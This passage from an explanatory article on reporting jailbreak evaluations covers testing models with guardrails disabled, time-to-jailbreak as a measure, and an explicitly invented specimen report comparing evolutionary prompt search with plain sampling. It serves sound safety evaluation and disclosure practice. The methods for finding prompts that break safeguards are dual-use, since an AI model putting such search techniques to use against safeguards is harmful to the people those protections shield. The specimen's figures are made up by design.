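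Such evaluators may also test systems that nobody else can use. For an earlier collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and model variants with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI switched off certain protections during testing. This access makes it much easier to find weaknesses and their causes. But the report has to state which protections were active, because a failure in a partly disabled system doesn't establish that the public product fails.

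Another measure is how long an expert needs to break the safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the safety research organization FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow class of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Time is easy to understand, but it depends on the expert's skill and tools, so a second team would need a description of both, and preferably times from several people.

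### A specimen report

The study in the table below is invented, including its models and numbers. It compares an evolutionary search with plain sampling on one open model. The main result comes from re-tests. To correct for judge errors, the study applies the earlier formula to each method's overall rate.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this target, evolutionary search finds more reliable prompts than plain sampling at equal cost |
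| Target | Model M, 8 billion parameters, 8-bit weights, file hash on record; temperature 0.7, up to 512 tokens, published system prompt, no external filter |
| Mutating model | Model G, version 3, temperature 0.9, the same for both methods |
| Judge | Open classifier J, version 2.1, threshold 0.5, no sampling |
| Judge errors | TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.05 for each method, from 400 re-test answers per method that two people labeled without seeing the verdicts |
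| Definition of failure | The answer gives specific, usable help with the harmful request; written guide in the archive |
| Starting prompts | Ten random sets of 50 from a pool of 2,000; each set starts one run of each method |
| Tuning | 500 target queries per method, on 30 requests that appear nowhere else in the study |
| Runs and budget | Ten runs per method; 800 search queries and 200 re-tests per run |
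| Selection rule | The 20 highest-scoring prompts from each run, with ties broken at random; team published the hash of the list before re-testing |
| Re-tests | Ten per prompt, each in a new conversation with a new seed |
| Score during the search | Selected prompts averaged 91% for evolution and 84% for sampling |
| Main result | 46% success in re-tests for evolution, 31% for sampling; difference 15 points, 95% interval 5 to 25, from ten pairs of runs |
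| Result corrected for judge errors | 48% and 31%; difference about 18 points |
| Spread between runs | Standard deviation 11 points for evolution and 10 for sampling; all 20 results in the archive |
| Most reliable prompt | 43 successes in 50 further re-tests, 95% interval 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Kinds of failure | Evolution found 14, of which 5 appeared in one run only and 4 in two; estimated total about 17 |
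| Dates and drift check | 2 to 16 November 2026; control prompts succeeded in 51% of 200 trials at the start and 49% at the end |
| Seeds and logs | Search seeds, request seeds, and every model answer and verdict in order |
| Software and hardware | Tagged code, full list of package versions, one named type of GPU |
| Stand-in task | Invented code word; evolution ahead by 12 points, 95% interval 3 to 21 |
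| Public files | Code, configuration, scores of all trials, category labels, hashes, and all stand-in prompts and answers |
| Restricted files | Harmful prompts and answers, in a university archive that decides on requests within 30 days and lets approved teams publish their findings |
| Notice to the developer | Full prompts and answers sent on 18 November 2026 |
| Limits | One target and one mutating model; no evidence about other models or larger budgets |
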